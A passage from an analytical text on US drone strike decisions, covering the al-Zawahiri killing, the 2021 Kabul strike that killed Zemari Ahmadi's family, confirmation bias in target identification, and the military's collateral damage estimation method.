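| Mark Frerichs, an American hostage, and Afghans awaiting relocation | Whether people far from the house would suffer for it |
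| Each adviser's own view | Whether anyone still objected |

The question about how officers had found him was the most useful for identifying him, because the answer would show whether every stream of intelligence depended on the same belief about the women in the house.

A separate group of lawyers found that al-Zawahiri was a lawful target because he still led al-Qaida and supported its attacks. Everyone at the July meeting strongly recommended approval, which is reassuring, though people speaking in turn in front of a president may be reluctant to break a consensus. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Watching al-Qaida chief's 'pattern of life' key to his death* (2022) reports that independent teams had reached similar conclusions about the probability that he was there. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they worked without seeing each other's answers. No official has published the probability.

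Officials told very few people about the operation, because a leak could have let al-Zawahiri escape. Even at the Pentagon, the CIA informed only a few people. This secrecy weakened the checking, since fewer people were able to notice a mistake.

### What happened on the balcony

American analysts spent 36 more hours on the intelligence before officials began to share the news of al-Zawahiri's death. Another team reviewed the government's information and concluded with high confidence that he was the only person killed. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said that the government had "visual confirmation" but no DNA, and that it did not expect or need any, according to The Hill's *Kirby* (2022). He did not make clear whether the visual evidence showed the body or only the man on the balcony before the missiles struck.

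Video of the strike alone could show that the missiles killed the man the CIA had been watching, but not that he was al-Zawahiri. American forces had taken bin Laden's body away to confirm his identity, but they made no attempt to recover al-Zawahiri's.

TRT World's *US kills top Al Qaeda leader Ayman al Zawahiri* reports that a senior intelligence official said a CIA ground team and aerial reconnaissance had confirmed the death. The White House official said that there were "zero American personnel on the ground in Kabul". Both statements could be true if the team's members were not American or if they watched from outside the city, but no official has publicly reconciled them.

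The Taliban first said a rocket had hit an empty house. Their fighters sealed off the site and pointed rifles at a BBC reporter who approached it. US officials said the Haqqanis hurried the family away, and treated this as part of a cover-up. The family's removal suggests that the Haqqanis had something to hide, but they would have had almost as much to hide if the strike had killed another al-Qaida leader.

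The Taliban's denials are also weak evidence. They had promised the United States to keep al-Qaida out, and admitting that its leader had lived in central Kabul would have embarrassed them. Amu TV's *Taliban says it hasn't found Zawahiri's body* (2022) reports that in late August their spokesman called his presence an "allegation" and said that nobody had found a body because the missile had completely destroyed the target. But the BBC had reported blown-out windows and remarkably little other damage to the house.

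Al-Qaida has never acknowledged al-Zawahiri's death or named a successor, as Harmouch and Hoffman (2026) point out in *Why Al-Qaeda Is Bringing Hamza bin Laden Back*. Its silence is poor evidence that he survived. In September 2026 the group also left out the blessing it customarily gives the dead when it released a video featuring bin Laden's son Hamza, whom the United States says it killed in 2019. UN monitors describe Saif al-Adel as al-Qaida's de facto leader. The simplest explanation is that al-Zawahiri died on the balcony.

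The claim that nobody else died has weaker support. The War Zone's *How The CIA's Hit On Terror Kingpin Zawahiri Went Down* reproduces a report that the strike also killed at least two relatives or advisers of Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban interior minister, and some Arab fighters. The White House official said there was no evidence of other casualties. The local reports relied on unnamed sources, and Zawahiri's solitary routine and the limited damage make them less plausible. But the Taliban kept outsiders away from the house in the first hours after the strike, and no independent investigation is publicly known to have established whether anyone else died.

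### Four months of watching

The decision took about four months from the first White House briefing. That gave analysts time to consider other explanations for the man upstairs, and a second team time to check their work. It also gave them time to learn when he was alone, which a quick look at the house would not have shown. Engineers studied the building and lawyers examined the file. Biden asked his advisers questions on 1 July and heard their answers on 25 July. He then authorised a strike for when an opportunity arose, and the CIA waited until the morning of 31 July.

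Eleven months earlier, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone crew followed a man for hours rather than months before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Waiting to strike al-Zawahiri carried relatively little risk. He was not known to be about to carry out an attack himself, and because he never left the house, he was likely to be there the next week. He might still have moved or learned that the CIA was watching, and he could go on directing al-Qaida in the meantime. But the routine that helped officials identify him also gave them good reason to think they had time to check.

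## Behaviour misread: the Kabul strike of August 2021

Zemari Ahmadi spent 29 August 2021 driving colleagues and supplies around Kabul for his employer, the American charity Nutrition and Education International. US drones followed his car for eight hours. Analysts suspected him because of where he drove, whom he met and what he loaded into his car, and they concluded that he was about to attack the city's airport. At 4:53 p.m. a missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

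### Warnings about a white Corolla

American troops were in the last days of their withdrawal from Afghanistan and flying people out of Kabul airport. On 26 August a suicide bomber there killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, carried out the attack, and intelligence reports warned that the group would strike again.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said in a briefing transcribed by U.S. Central Command (2021) that his officers received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the drone strike, some of which conflicted with what the drones were showing. A white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in the reports. This was a poor description to search by because the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and often features in threat reports about Kabul, as Just Security's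 *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out.

The intelligence also pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching it when Ahmadi's car pulled up. The strike cell, a team in Qatar responsible for stopping attacks on the evacuation, picked out his car because it stopped there.

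### Eight hours of observation

The times below come from McKenzie's briefing. Many of the inferences come from the military's first investigation, which Krebs quotes at length. US Central Command released parts of it in January 2023, after The New York Times sued for them. The account of what Ahmadi was really doing comes from two of the newspaper's reporters, Matthieu Aikins and Azmat Khan, in Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Drone Killed 10 Afghans, Including Aid Worker & 7 Kids* and Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022).

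| Time | What the drones showed | What analysts inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The Corolla stops at the watched compound, and the men in it collect a bag | Contact with ISIS-K planners | Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop |
| 9:05–9:35 | The car picks up another man with a bag and drives to a second compound | A visit to an unknown compound | The men were going to the charity's office |
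| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs | An apparent match with a new report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | Ahmadi had brought empty water containers to the office |
| 12:11–1:27 p.m. | The car stops at an office building, then heads back by another route | An "erratic" journey, like those ISIS-K cells make to avoid cameras | Ahmadi was on his working rounds |
| 2:00–3:47 | Men carefully load the boot at the second compound | Explosives, judging by the items' size, apparent weight and careful handling | At 2:35 Ahmadi and a colleague filled the containers with water for his home, where it was scarce |
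| 4:11–4:39 | The car drops off three passengers, one at a time | The men he met that day belonged to the cell | Ahmadi was dropping off the men who had left the office with him |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard, the gate closes and a man approaches | A staging point for the attack, and a co-conspirator | Ahmadi had come home, and the man was his cousin |

The strike cell fired two minutes after the car arrived. It reported two adult men, one in the car and one outside it. But Ahmadi's children, nieces and nephews had run out to greet him, as they did every day, and his family said a boy had climbed in to help him park. The children who died were between 2 and 16 years old, according to CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war. The cousin, Naser, had once worked as a contractor for the US military.

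The military continued to misread the evidence after the strike. The flames were larger than the missile alone should have caused, which seemed to prove that the car had been carrying explosives. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, cited "secondary explosions" on 1 September when he called the attack a "righteous strike". But three weapons experts consulted for The New York Times found no sign of a second large blast, such as collapsed walls or stripped plants. The military eventually concluded that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause of the large flames.

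### How ordinary acts became evidence

Everything the drones recorded fit both preparations for an attack and an aid worker's ordinary day. An observation helps to distinguish the two only if a bomber is more likely to produce it than an innocent driver. Seeing a man load a car carefully does little to show which he is, because he would be careful with either explosives or full water containers.

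These invented figures illustrate how the error could grow. Suppose 5,000 white Corollas were on Kabul's roads and one belonged to the attackers. Suppose the attackers' car had a 50 per cent chance of stopping at the compound that morning, and every other Corolla had a one-in-a-thousand chance. On average, about five of the other Corollas would stop there, against 0.5 for the attackers' car, so the probability that a Corolla seen there was the attackers' would be about 9 per cent.

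Suppose analysts then saw four more suspicious acts, each 1.5 times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. If the acts were independent, they would raise the probability that the analysts were watching a bomber to about 34 per cent. Analysts who believed each act was five times as likely from a bomber would reach 98 per cent from the same video.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Here it would make analysts use five where they should use 1.5. Watching for longer makes the mistake worse, because it gives them more acts to misread. McKenzie cited the eight hours of observation as proof that this was "not a rushed strike". The extra hours would have protected Ahmadi only if someone had used them to test whether he was innocent.

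The result also depends on whether ISIS-K had any connection with the compound. If it had none, the stop there was not evidence, and even the inflated figures would give a probability of only about 11 per cent. McKenzie maintained that the compound was "very definitely" linked to ISIS-K. He first said that the group had fired rockets from it the next day, but later in the briefing he said the rockets came from near it.

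In a second investigation, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, concluded instead that the intelligence was probably sound and that the mistake was connecting it to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The military never found the Corolla that the reports described.

### What the inspector general found

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page public summary of his classified report, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found that those involved had broken no law and had sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that he accepted that the same intelligence could also be read as benign.

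The teams operating the drones could pass extra context to the strike cell only through a secure chat channel. Just Security, citing press reports, reports that CIA analysts saw signs of children before the launch, but they were working elsewhere and their warning did not reach the operators in time. The strike cell also did not know that the second compound, where the car spent more than three and a half hours that day, was the office of an American charity.

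Investigators later found that the video showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice. According to Just Security, Said later acknowledged to The New York Times that the footage showed two children and four adults nine seconds before the launch.

Analysts told the first investigation that trees, an overhanging roof and poor video made it hard to see people in the courtyard. One eventually noticed movement from the house but "did not have time to react". Said's defence of the operators may be fair, since they had two minutes and a poor view. But when the view is obstructed, failing to see a child is weak evidence that no child is there. The car had just entered a walled home on a residential street in the late afternoon, so the staff should have expected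 a family unless they had good evidence that the house was empty.

According to the released records, a new intelligence report arrived after the commander had approved the strike, indicating that the target had put off the attack until the next day. Krebs writes that those involved did not want to lose sight of the car and carried on. If the report was about the man in the Corolla, he was no longer an imminent threat. If it was about somebody else, the strike cell had reason to doubt that it was following the right car. The team might have distrusted the report because so many had conflicted that day, but it needed to resolve the question before firing.

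### Objections to the legal finding

Said judged the strike by what the people involved knew at the time, which is the correct legal perspective, and found their conclusion "not unreasonable". In December 2021, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin decided to discipline nobody, as two generals, including McKenzie, had recommended.

Critics say the military should have gathered better information, even if its conclusion was reasonable given what it had. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Krebs found no evidence in the released records that anyone tried to check the car's number plate or identify the driver. Just Security asks why, after twenty years in Kabul, the military had no working list that would have identified the charity's office as a civilian site. McKenzie said that no American forces or local partners were on the ground outside the airport, which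 limited what the strike cell could check, but it could still have searched records for the address.

Another objection concerns Naser, whom analysts classed as a co-conspirator when he walked up to a car they already suspected. Just Security questions what standard of evidence allows that inference, since a mistake about the driver would then lead analysts to misjudge everyone he meets. The strike came almost two years before the Defense Department accepted that commanders must presume a person is a civilian.

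Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA called the official explanation "insufficient" in the organisation's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) and said that long-standing problems in how the military analyses intelligence had gone unaddressed. The Intercept (2021) argued that the case showed how "razor thin" the evidence for a fatal strike can be.

Said's finding is much more persuasive as a judgement about individuals than as a judgement that the military as a whole took every feasible precaution. Criminal guilt usually requires intent or recklessness, and he found that the operators honestly believed they were saving lives. Said referred to classified intelligence that supported his view of the car, but outsiders cannot examine it.

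### What the airport bombing changed

The attack of 26 August made analysts more suspicious of ordinary objects. The bomber had used a computer bag, and three days later analysts saw a man hand over a computer bag. Said told reporters that the similarity "wasn't lost on people". One analyst recalled that "the risk of failure to prevent an imminent attack weighed heavily".

Fear of another bombing was a good reason to accept less certainty before firing, but it did not make Ahmadi's containers more likely to hold explosives. Analysts counted the danger twice if they let it influence both judgements.

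The danger also did not justify firing on a very slim chance that the target was a bomber. An approver should compare the harm of killing the wrong man with the expected harm of waiting. The airport bombing killed at least 183 people, and the drone strike killed ten. If firing at once had been the only way to stop another such bombing, a strike would have been justified, counting deaths alone, at any probability above about 5 per cent. But the car was parked about three kilometres from the airport, drones were watching it, and the military had closed the airport gates. Suppose that studying the courtyard for a few more minutes would have raised a real bomber's chance of success by two percentage points. The expected loss from waiting would then have been fewer than four deaths, and the threshold would have been about 73 per cent.

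McKenzie defended the timing of the strike by arguing that the car could reach the airport "in a matter of moments" and that hitting it while it was stationary would endanger fewer civilians. That is a good reason not to let a suspected bomb drive off, but a weaker one for firing within two minutes of the car's arrival, before anyone had properly checked a courtyard that the drones could barely see into. The report that the attack had moved to the next day made waiting look even safer.

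He also told reporters that his forces "did not have the luxury of time" to build up a pattern of life. A few days of observation might have shown that Ahmadi often took water home from the office. But the staff could have checked what the office was without waiting that long.

### Misreadings with and without a deadline

Airwars (2023), an organisation that monitors civilian harm, found similar errors recorded in declassified reviews of the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In Ramadi in 2015, targeting staff thought they saw a man dragging "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers who replayed the video on a 62-inch screen saw a person moving with a child. In Raqqa in 2016, forces watched a building for six hours and still wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The strike killed at least seven civilians. Another strike, in 2017, hit a car because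 it was moving fast, and killed two children. Airwars chose these cases because they went wrong, so they do not show how often analysts misread behaviour.

The CIA's warning in Kabul seems to have arrived too late. In the Uruzgan attack of 2010, the screeners reported two children in time, but the pilot passed this on as two "possible" children, so the controller on the ground could not tell that the screeners were surer than the crew. The crew could have avoided this by repeating the screeners' exact words and then adding that it disagreed.

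A strike in Syria shows that misidentification can happen without an obvious emergency. At 11:42 a.m. on 3 May 2023, a US drone killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, as he grazed his sheep outside Qurqaniya, a village in the north-west. The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, named him as a civilian at 1:09 p.m., according to a timeline from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. At 2:56 p.m. Central Command announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader.

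The command ordered a formal investigation on 6 June, almost five weeks later. Investigators found that US forces had "misidentified" their target and killed Masto instead, Task & Purpose reports. The command received the findings in November 2023 but published only a summary, in May 2024. According to ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer*, the investigation concluded that the strike complied with the law and military policy, but identified "several issues that could be improved". The investigation recommended no action against anyone, according to CBS News.

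Most of the findings are secret, including why analysts believed the shepherd was an al-Qaeda leader. They may have misread his behaviour, followed the wrong phone or trusted a bad informant. But the case weakens a claim that both McKenzie and Said made after Kabul, that the Kabul error came from unusual circumstances and had little bearing on more deliberate strikes. Central Command described the Syrian strike as a counterterrorism operation against a particular leader and has not mentioned any imminent attack.

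### Three ways to challenge the file

Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. According to Just Security, his proposals included red-teaming, in which people look for flaws in their colleagues' case.

One simple check is to assign one person to argue that the suspect is innocent. In Kabul, that person could have offered an ordinary explanation for each of the car's stops and asked who owned the building where it spent half the morning. Having this role also makes it easier to object when colleagues fear that hesitation will lead to deaths.

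But people can easily dismiss objections from someone whose job is to object, and a commander may take the appointment as proof that the case has been tested. A dissenter who accepted that the compound belonged to ISIS-K would have started from the same mistake as everyone else. The role is likely to help most if the dissenter can question the original intelligence, demand a specific check and speak directly to the approver. Officials had a separate team review the bin Laden case in 2011, but they had far more time than the strike cell in Kabul.

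As a second remedy, analysts can write down before they start watching what would count against their identification. For the Corolla, the list might have included a long stay at a known workplace, the driver dropping off all his passengers, and children coming out to greet him. Each item has to be something an attacker would be unlikely to do. Simply stopping at an office would not qualify, because a bomber might do that too. If a bomber were only a tenth as likely as an ordinary driver to take a loaded car home to a family, seeing the driver do so would reduce the probability in the earlier example from 98 to about 86 per cent, even if analysts still overrated every other act.

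Such a list works better if it also includes what the team will do when an item appears. "If a report places the attack tomorrow, hold fire until we know which car it refers to" would have given the Kabul team an instruction when the late report arrived. Analysts under pressure can explain away a surprise much more easily if nobody has agreed in advance what it would mean. The list takes little time to write, and the team could have begun it at 8:52 that morning.

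The third remedy is to show the live video to everyone who can help interpret it, including analysts from other agencies, and let them speak directly to the strike cell. This would address the failure to pass on the CIA's warning. But extra viewers may add little if they have all heard that the car belongs to a bomber, so some should watch without being told what their colleagues suspect and report who and what they see. Any viewer should be able to call for a pause by voice, because a typed message may arrive too late.

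Video can also distract from other information. The footage did not show the report of a postponed attack or the name of the charity. Sharing the footage would have improved the chance of spotting the children, but catching the mistake about Ahmadi required checking the compound, the office or the car.

### What happened to the reforms

Said limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities. The department sent his full report to operational commanders, who were to make corrections "as appropriate". The published summary does not require a dissenter, a list of contrary observations or a shared video feed.

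The Pentagon went further in August 2022 with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which covered US operations generally and included measures against confirmation bias. The plan also required the armed services and defence intelligence organisations to review how they train the people who interpret imagery. Airwars described the work as under way in June 2023, a month after the strike that killed Masto.

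The programme lost political support when the administration changed. In March 2025, press reports said that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth was moving to close the programme's two main offices: the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised commanders, and an office that oversaw policy. Congress had written the Center into law in 2022, so the department could cut its staff and work but could not abolish it without new legislation. With less central support, it depends more on each commander whether anyone in a strike cell is assigned to argue that the suspect is innocent.

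## Estimating harm to bystanders: the US collateral damage method

The strike cell in Kabul counted two men in Zemari Ahmadi's courtyard, took both for attackers, and killed ten civilians. Before a strike, US military staff use a standard procedure, the collateral damage estimation methodology, to estimate harm to civilians, look for ways to reduce it, and determine how senior the person approving the attack must be. The procedure also covers drones. In a letter that Manes (2010) attached to a court declaration, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that weapons fired by drones are generally "treated identically" to those fired by other aircraft.

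The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies across the US armed forces. A classified edition has since replaced it, so current practice may differ.

### The questions, in order

Staff must answer five questions before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
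2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must a higher level of command decide?

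The process stops if nobody has identified the target. But the analyst preparing the estimate only confirms that someone else has identified it, and does not check whether they were right. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack was a legitimate military target. The 2015 definition lists ways of identifying a target but does not state how certain anyone must be.

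In both editions, the Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The analyst nevertheless has to assume that nobody has made this error.

### Five levels of analysis

Analysts work through as many as five levels to answer the middle three questions. At each of the first four, they mark an area around the target in which the risk to civilians would be unacceptable, then look for homes, schools, mosques and other civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise, it is "high" and they move to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon make the area smaller.

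| Level | What analysts do |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirm the identification and the legal authority to attack, then search a deliberately wide area for anything civilian |
| 2. General analysis | Search a smaller area, on the assumption that forces will use a guided weapon |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Repeat the search for a particular weapon |
| 4. Refined analysis | Restrict how forces use the weapon and consider how nearby buildings are constructed |
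| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure |

Some targets require the fifth level no matter how few buildings are nearby. These targets include places with both military and civilian uses, and places where the enemy is known to be holding human shields.

Only the fifth level estimates the number of casualties. A chart in the Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), has "no" beside casualties for the first four levels. A commander who receives a "low" estimate at level 2 may therefore think that no civilians will be hurt, although nobody has counted any people. Analysts have searched for buildings, usually on images, and they have to warn the commander about the extra risk only if the images are more than 90 days old.

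At level 5, analysts multiply the floor area the attack would affect by the typical occupancy of that kind of building, then adjust for the share of people likely to be hurt. Regional commands supply tables of typical occupancy for day, for night, and for events such as religious holidays. If observers have better information about a particular building, analysts use that instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count", and warn that estimates are perishable. A figure based on observation is valid only while observers maintain both the identification and the pattern of life.

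When the chance to strike may soon pass, an aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a quicker "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that increases the risk.

### The cut-off value

Under the 2015 rules, staff compared the level 5 estimate with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. If the expected number of civilian casualties exceeded that value, the command had to send the decision to the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it. The secretary or the president could set the value for each operation, and a regional commander could set one if they did not.

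Suppose the cut-off is five, and analysts expect eight casualties by day and three by night. The estimate is then low, provided forces attack only at night. If analysts expect eight by day and six by night, the estimate is high, and the decision goes to Washington.

The cut-off determined who approved a strike, not whether it was lawful. An attack expected to kill two civilians could fall below the cut-off and still be illegal if the target had little military value. If analysts missed a family, the approver would not know about the danger to them, and the low estimate might also keep the file from reaching senior officials who could have asked who lived there.

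The cut-off figures have mostly become public through former officials and the press. Marc Garlasco, whom The Intercept (2022) describes as a former chief of high-value targeting at the Pentagon, has said the cut-off was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A strike expected to kill that many civilians needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush. In April 2016, USA Today reported that commanders in the war against Islamic State could approve some strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that Lloyd Austin was known to give commanders flexibility when a cut-off would have blocked a strike. Israeli forces reportedly used numerical limits on civilian deaths in Gaza.

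The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. It said in a statement to Defense Daily that the change was among the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told Defense Daily that something like a cut-off is "critical". She argued that without one, nothing forces commanders entering a new theatre to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

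A reasonable objection to a fixed cut-off is that staff can come to treat it as an allowance. If the cut-off is ten expected deaths, an estimate of nine may seem acceptable even for a minor target. That is a reason to train commanders to weigh every expected death, but some rule is still needed to send the most dangerous strikes to a more senior official. The current edition may contain such a rule, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what has replaced the cut-off.

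### What the number leaves out

An estimate of civilian casualties depends on who counts as a civilian. In Kabul, an estimate that accepted the labels given to the two men in the courtyard would have counted neither as a civilian. Suppose staff are 90 per cent sure that a man is a militant leader, and that if they are wrong, he and his two companions are all civilians. Even with nobody else nearby, the strike would kill an average of 0.1 × 3, or 0.3, civilians. Ten such strikes would kill about three civilians, although staff who assumed the identification was correct would have estimated zero for each strike.

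The count can also leave out people inside the target building. On the level 5 worksheet, analysts enter nearby civilian buildings, but they enter the target only if it has both a civilian and a military use. They add human shields if intelligence shows that any are present. If analysts class a compound as purely military and do not know that a prisoner is inside, the worksheet will not include him.

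The method also does not account for passers-by, such as pedestrians and people in cars, unless staff can predict their presence. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, because nobody can predict exactly where people outside will be. Ahmadi's children were indoors until they ran out to meet his car.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also exclude weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, which occur when a strike sets off fuel or ammunition, from the estimate. They tell commanders to keep the extra risk in mind, but offer no way to calculate it. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after planners had concluded that civilian deaths were unlikely. The explosives blew up and devastated the surrounding district, killing about 70 people or more, many of them civilians. A Dutch commission of inquiry reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands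 had relied heavily on American intelligence and had little of its own to check it against. The aircraft had crews, but a drone strike on a suspected explosives store carries the same risk.

### When "zero expected" means "none seen"

A careful watch can still produce a misleading count of zero bystanders, as an invented example shows. Suppose militants are using a house in a district where half of such houses also contain a family of five. A drone watches for two hours at midday and sees only men. A family would stay out of sight for that long 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because of the heat.

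Of 100 houses like this one, 50 have a family inside, and the drone fails to see the family at 20 of them. It therefore sees no family at 70 houses, the 50 without one and the 20 where it missed one, so 29 per cent of those 70 have a family inside. The 70 houses contain an average of about 1.4 civilians each.

If analysts had used a table of typical occupancy, they would have assumed that some people were at home. Using what they saw through the drone's camera instead would have reduced the estimate to zero. If everyone in the house would be hurt, an average occupancy of 1.4 would become an estimate of 2, because the method rounds up. With a cut-off of one, the decision would then have gone to Washington, but with an estimate of zero it would have stayed with a local commander.

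Watching for longer helps if the family behaves normally. After four separate two-hour periods without a sighting, each with the same 40 per cent chance of missing the family, the probability that a family is inside falls to about 2.5 per cent. But more video does very little to reveal a person someone is deliberately hiding.

### Two hostages in an al-Qaida compound

In January 2015 a US drone strike hit a compound in the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region. It killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor kidnapped in Pakistan in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker kidnapped there in 2012. It also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaida leader.

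President Barack Obama announced the deaths that April. He said officials had relied on intelligence including "hundreds of hours of surveillance", and had believed that the compound belonged to al-Qaida, that no civilians were present and that capture was impossible. His press secretary, Josh Earnest, said officials had judged with near certainty that the strike would not harm civilians, and acknowledged that they were wrong.

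The CIA reportedly carried out the strike. The Joint Chiefs' instruction does not list the agency among the organisations it covers, so the CIA may have used a different method to estimate harm, but it also had to count people it could not see. According to The New York Times, officers who watched the aftermath had expected four bodies but saw people pull six from the rubble.

Obama said that al-Qaida had been hiding the two men. The government has not published the surveillance record or explained where in the compound they were, but captors have good reason to keep hostages away from windows and open yards when drones are overhead. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance, before surveillance began, that the compound held a hidden captive, and that hundreds of hours of video had only a 5 per cent chance of revealing one. Seeing nobody would lower the probability from 10 per cent to about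 9.5. The same video might have nearly ruled out a family that went in and out normally, so officials could have had excellent evidence about ordinary residents but almost none about hostages.

As in the case of al-Zawahiri's family, the evidence that made the compound a target should also have made officials worry about who else was inside. Al-Qaida was known to hold hostages in the region, so they had reason to ask which hostages were still missing and whether surveillance could have detected one.

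The government did not know that Farouq was there either, and had not been targeting him. Officials had approved an attack on a place and the unnamed men who used it. They could be right that those men belonged to al-Qaida without knowing who was inside.

A rule requiring officials to rule out every possible hidden captive would forbid almost any strike on a building. Obama said that an initial review had found the operation consistent with the government's guidelines. If so, officials could be nearly certain that no civilians were present on the basis of video that was unlikely to show a hostage. An approver might still accept that risk for an important enough target, but only after hearing that "no civilians present" meant none that the drone could have seen.

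### Comparing forecasts with the dead

The obvious way to test the method is to compare each estimate with what investigators later find at the site. The military has the estimates but often cannot send anyone to look, while the journalists and human rights groups who sometimes reach the site rarely see the estimates.

The best public material comes from Azmat Khan of The New York Times, who obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The newspaper published them in December 2021, after she had visited many of the sites. In July 2016 US special operations forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the strike hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. The forces knew that many people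 were there but mistook them for fighters.

Khan found that Pentagon reviewers blamed misidentification in only 4 per cent of the cases where the Pentagon accepted that civilians had been harmed. At the sites she visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the casualties. Both figures are well below the "most" in the Joint Chiefs' note, but that note dates from 2009 and drew on earlier fighting, and the definitions may differ. The reviewers may also have missed errors because they were watching the same video as the people who made them. Khan's sites were not a random sample of strikes, so her percentages do not give an overall error rate.

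Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, told the newspaper that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that the military tries to learn from them. Any air war involves mistakes, but many of the files contained no lesson that could have prevented the next one.

Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, examined classified data on air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. In a study partly released in 2013, he found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. If staff used the same estimation rules for both, the rules alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Lewis pointed to fighter pilots' additional training in avoiding civilian harm. Commanders may also have used drones against different kinds of target, but outsiders cannot check this because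 the data remain secret.

A critic quoted by Defense Daily argues that using past strikes to recalibrate the model could help commanders as well as civilians. Recalibration would correct underestimates of casualties, and where the model overestimates them, it would permit strikes that false concern now prevents. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Better weapons data would improve the forecast of which buildings an attack damages. To forecast better who is inside, the military would have to find out after strikes who had been there, which aerial video often cannot show.

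Official totals have a similar problem. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that US strikes outside war zones had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants from 2009 to 2015, while independent groups had counted from about 200 to more than 900. The government replied that it had intelligence the groups lacked and that militants spread false reports. Congress now requires the Pentagon to describe the general reasons for such differences, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations*. Those explanations do not show whether the original forecasts were accurate. As with the boat strikes, if the military classed a dead man as a militant, an estimate of zero civilian deaths appears correct unless somebody later questions the label.

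### What should come with the number

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measure they use to reduce harm. An approver also needs to know the assumptions and uncertainties behind what analysts report about the people who might be harmed.

A range is more useful than a single figure. The invented house contains either no family or a family of five, so an average of 1.4 civilians matches no possible outcome. The staff should report that there are probably no civilians inside, but a 29 per cent chance of five.

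The estimate should also include the time of the last count. If people arrive at a house at random, on average one every 30 minutes, there is about a 28 per cent chance that at least one has arrived since a count made ten minutes ago. The time of the count matters most when staff are relying on an earlier count while a strike awaits approval.

The staff should name the parts of the site that nobody has seen, such as back rooms, cellars and covered yards, and say whether the surveillance could have detected a person there. The drone footage may show only that no civilians were seen in the courtyard, not that there are none in the compound.

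Finally, the estimate should include the assumption that the target is correctly identified and the probability that this assumption is wrong. For the invented house, a full report might read: "We have seen no civilians since 14:10. We cannot see into the back rooms, and there is a 29 per cent chance that a family of five is inside. This assumes that the man is the commander we are looking for, which we think is 90 per cent likely. If he is not, he and his two companions are probably civilians too."

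## Confidence and the cost of delay: decisions on Osama bin Laden, 1998 to 2011

An official deciding whether to approve a strike can wait for better intelligence, but the target may leave in the meantime. American officials faced this choice several times while hunting Osama bin Laden. Most of their plans involved cruise missiles or a helicopter raid, although in 2011 they also considered a drone. These decisions are useful examples because investigators and participants have described in unusual detail how sure officials were and what they feared losing by waiting.

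### Three chances to strike

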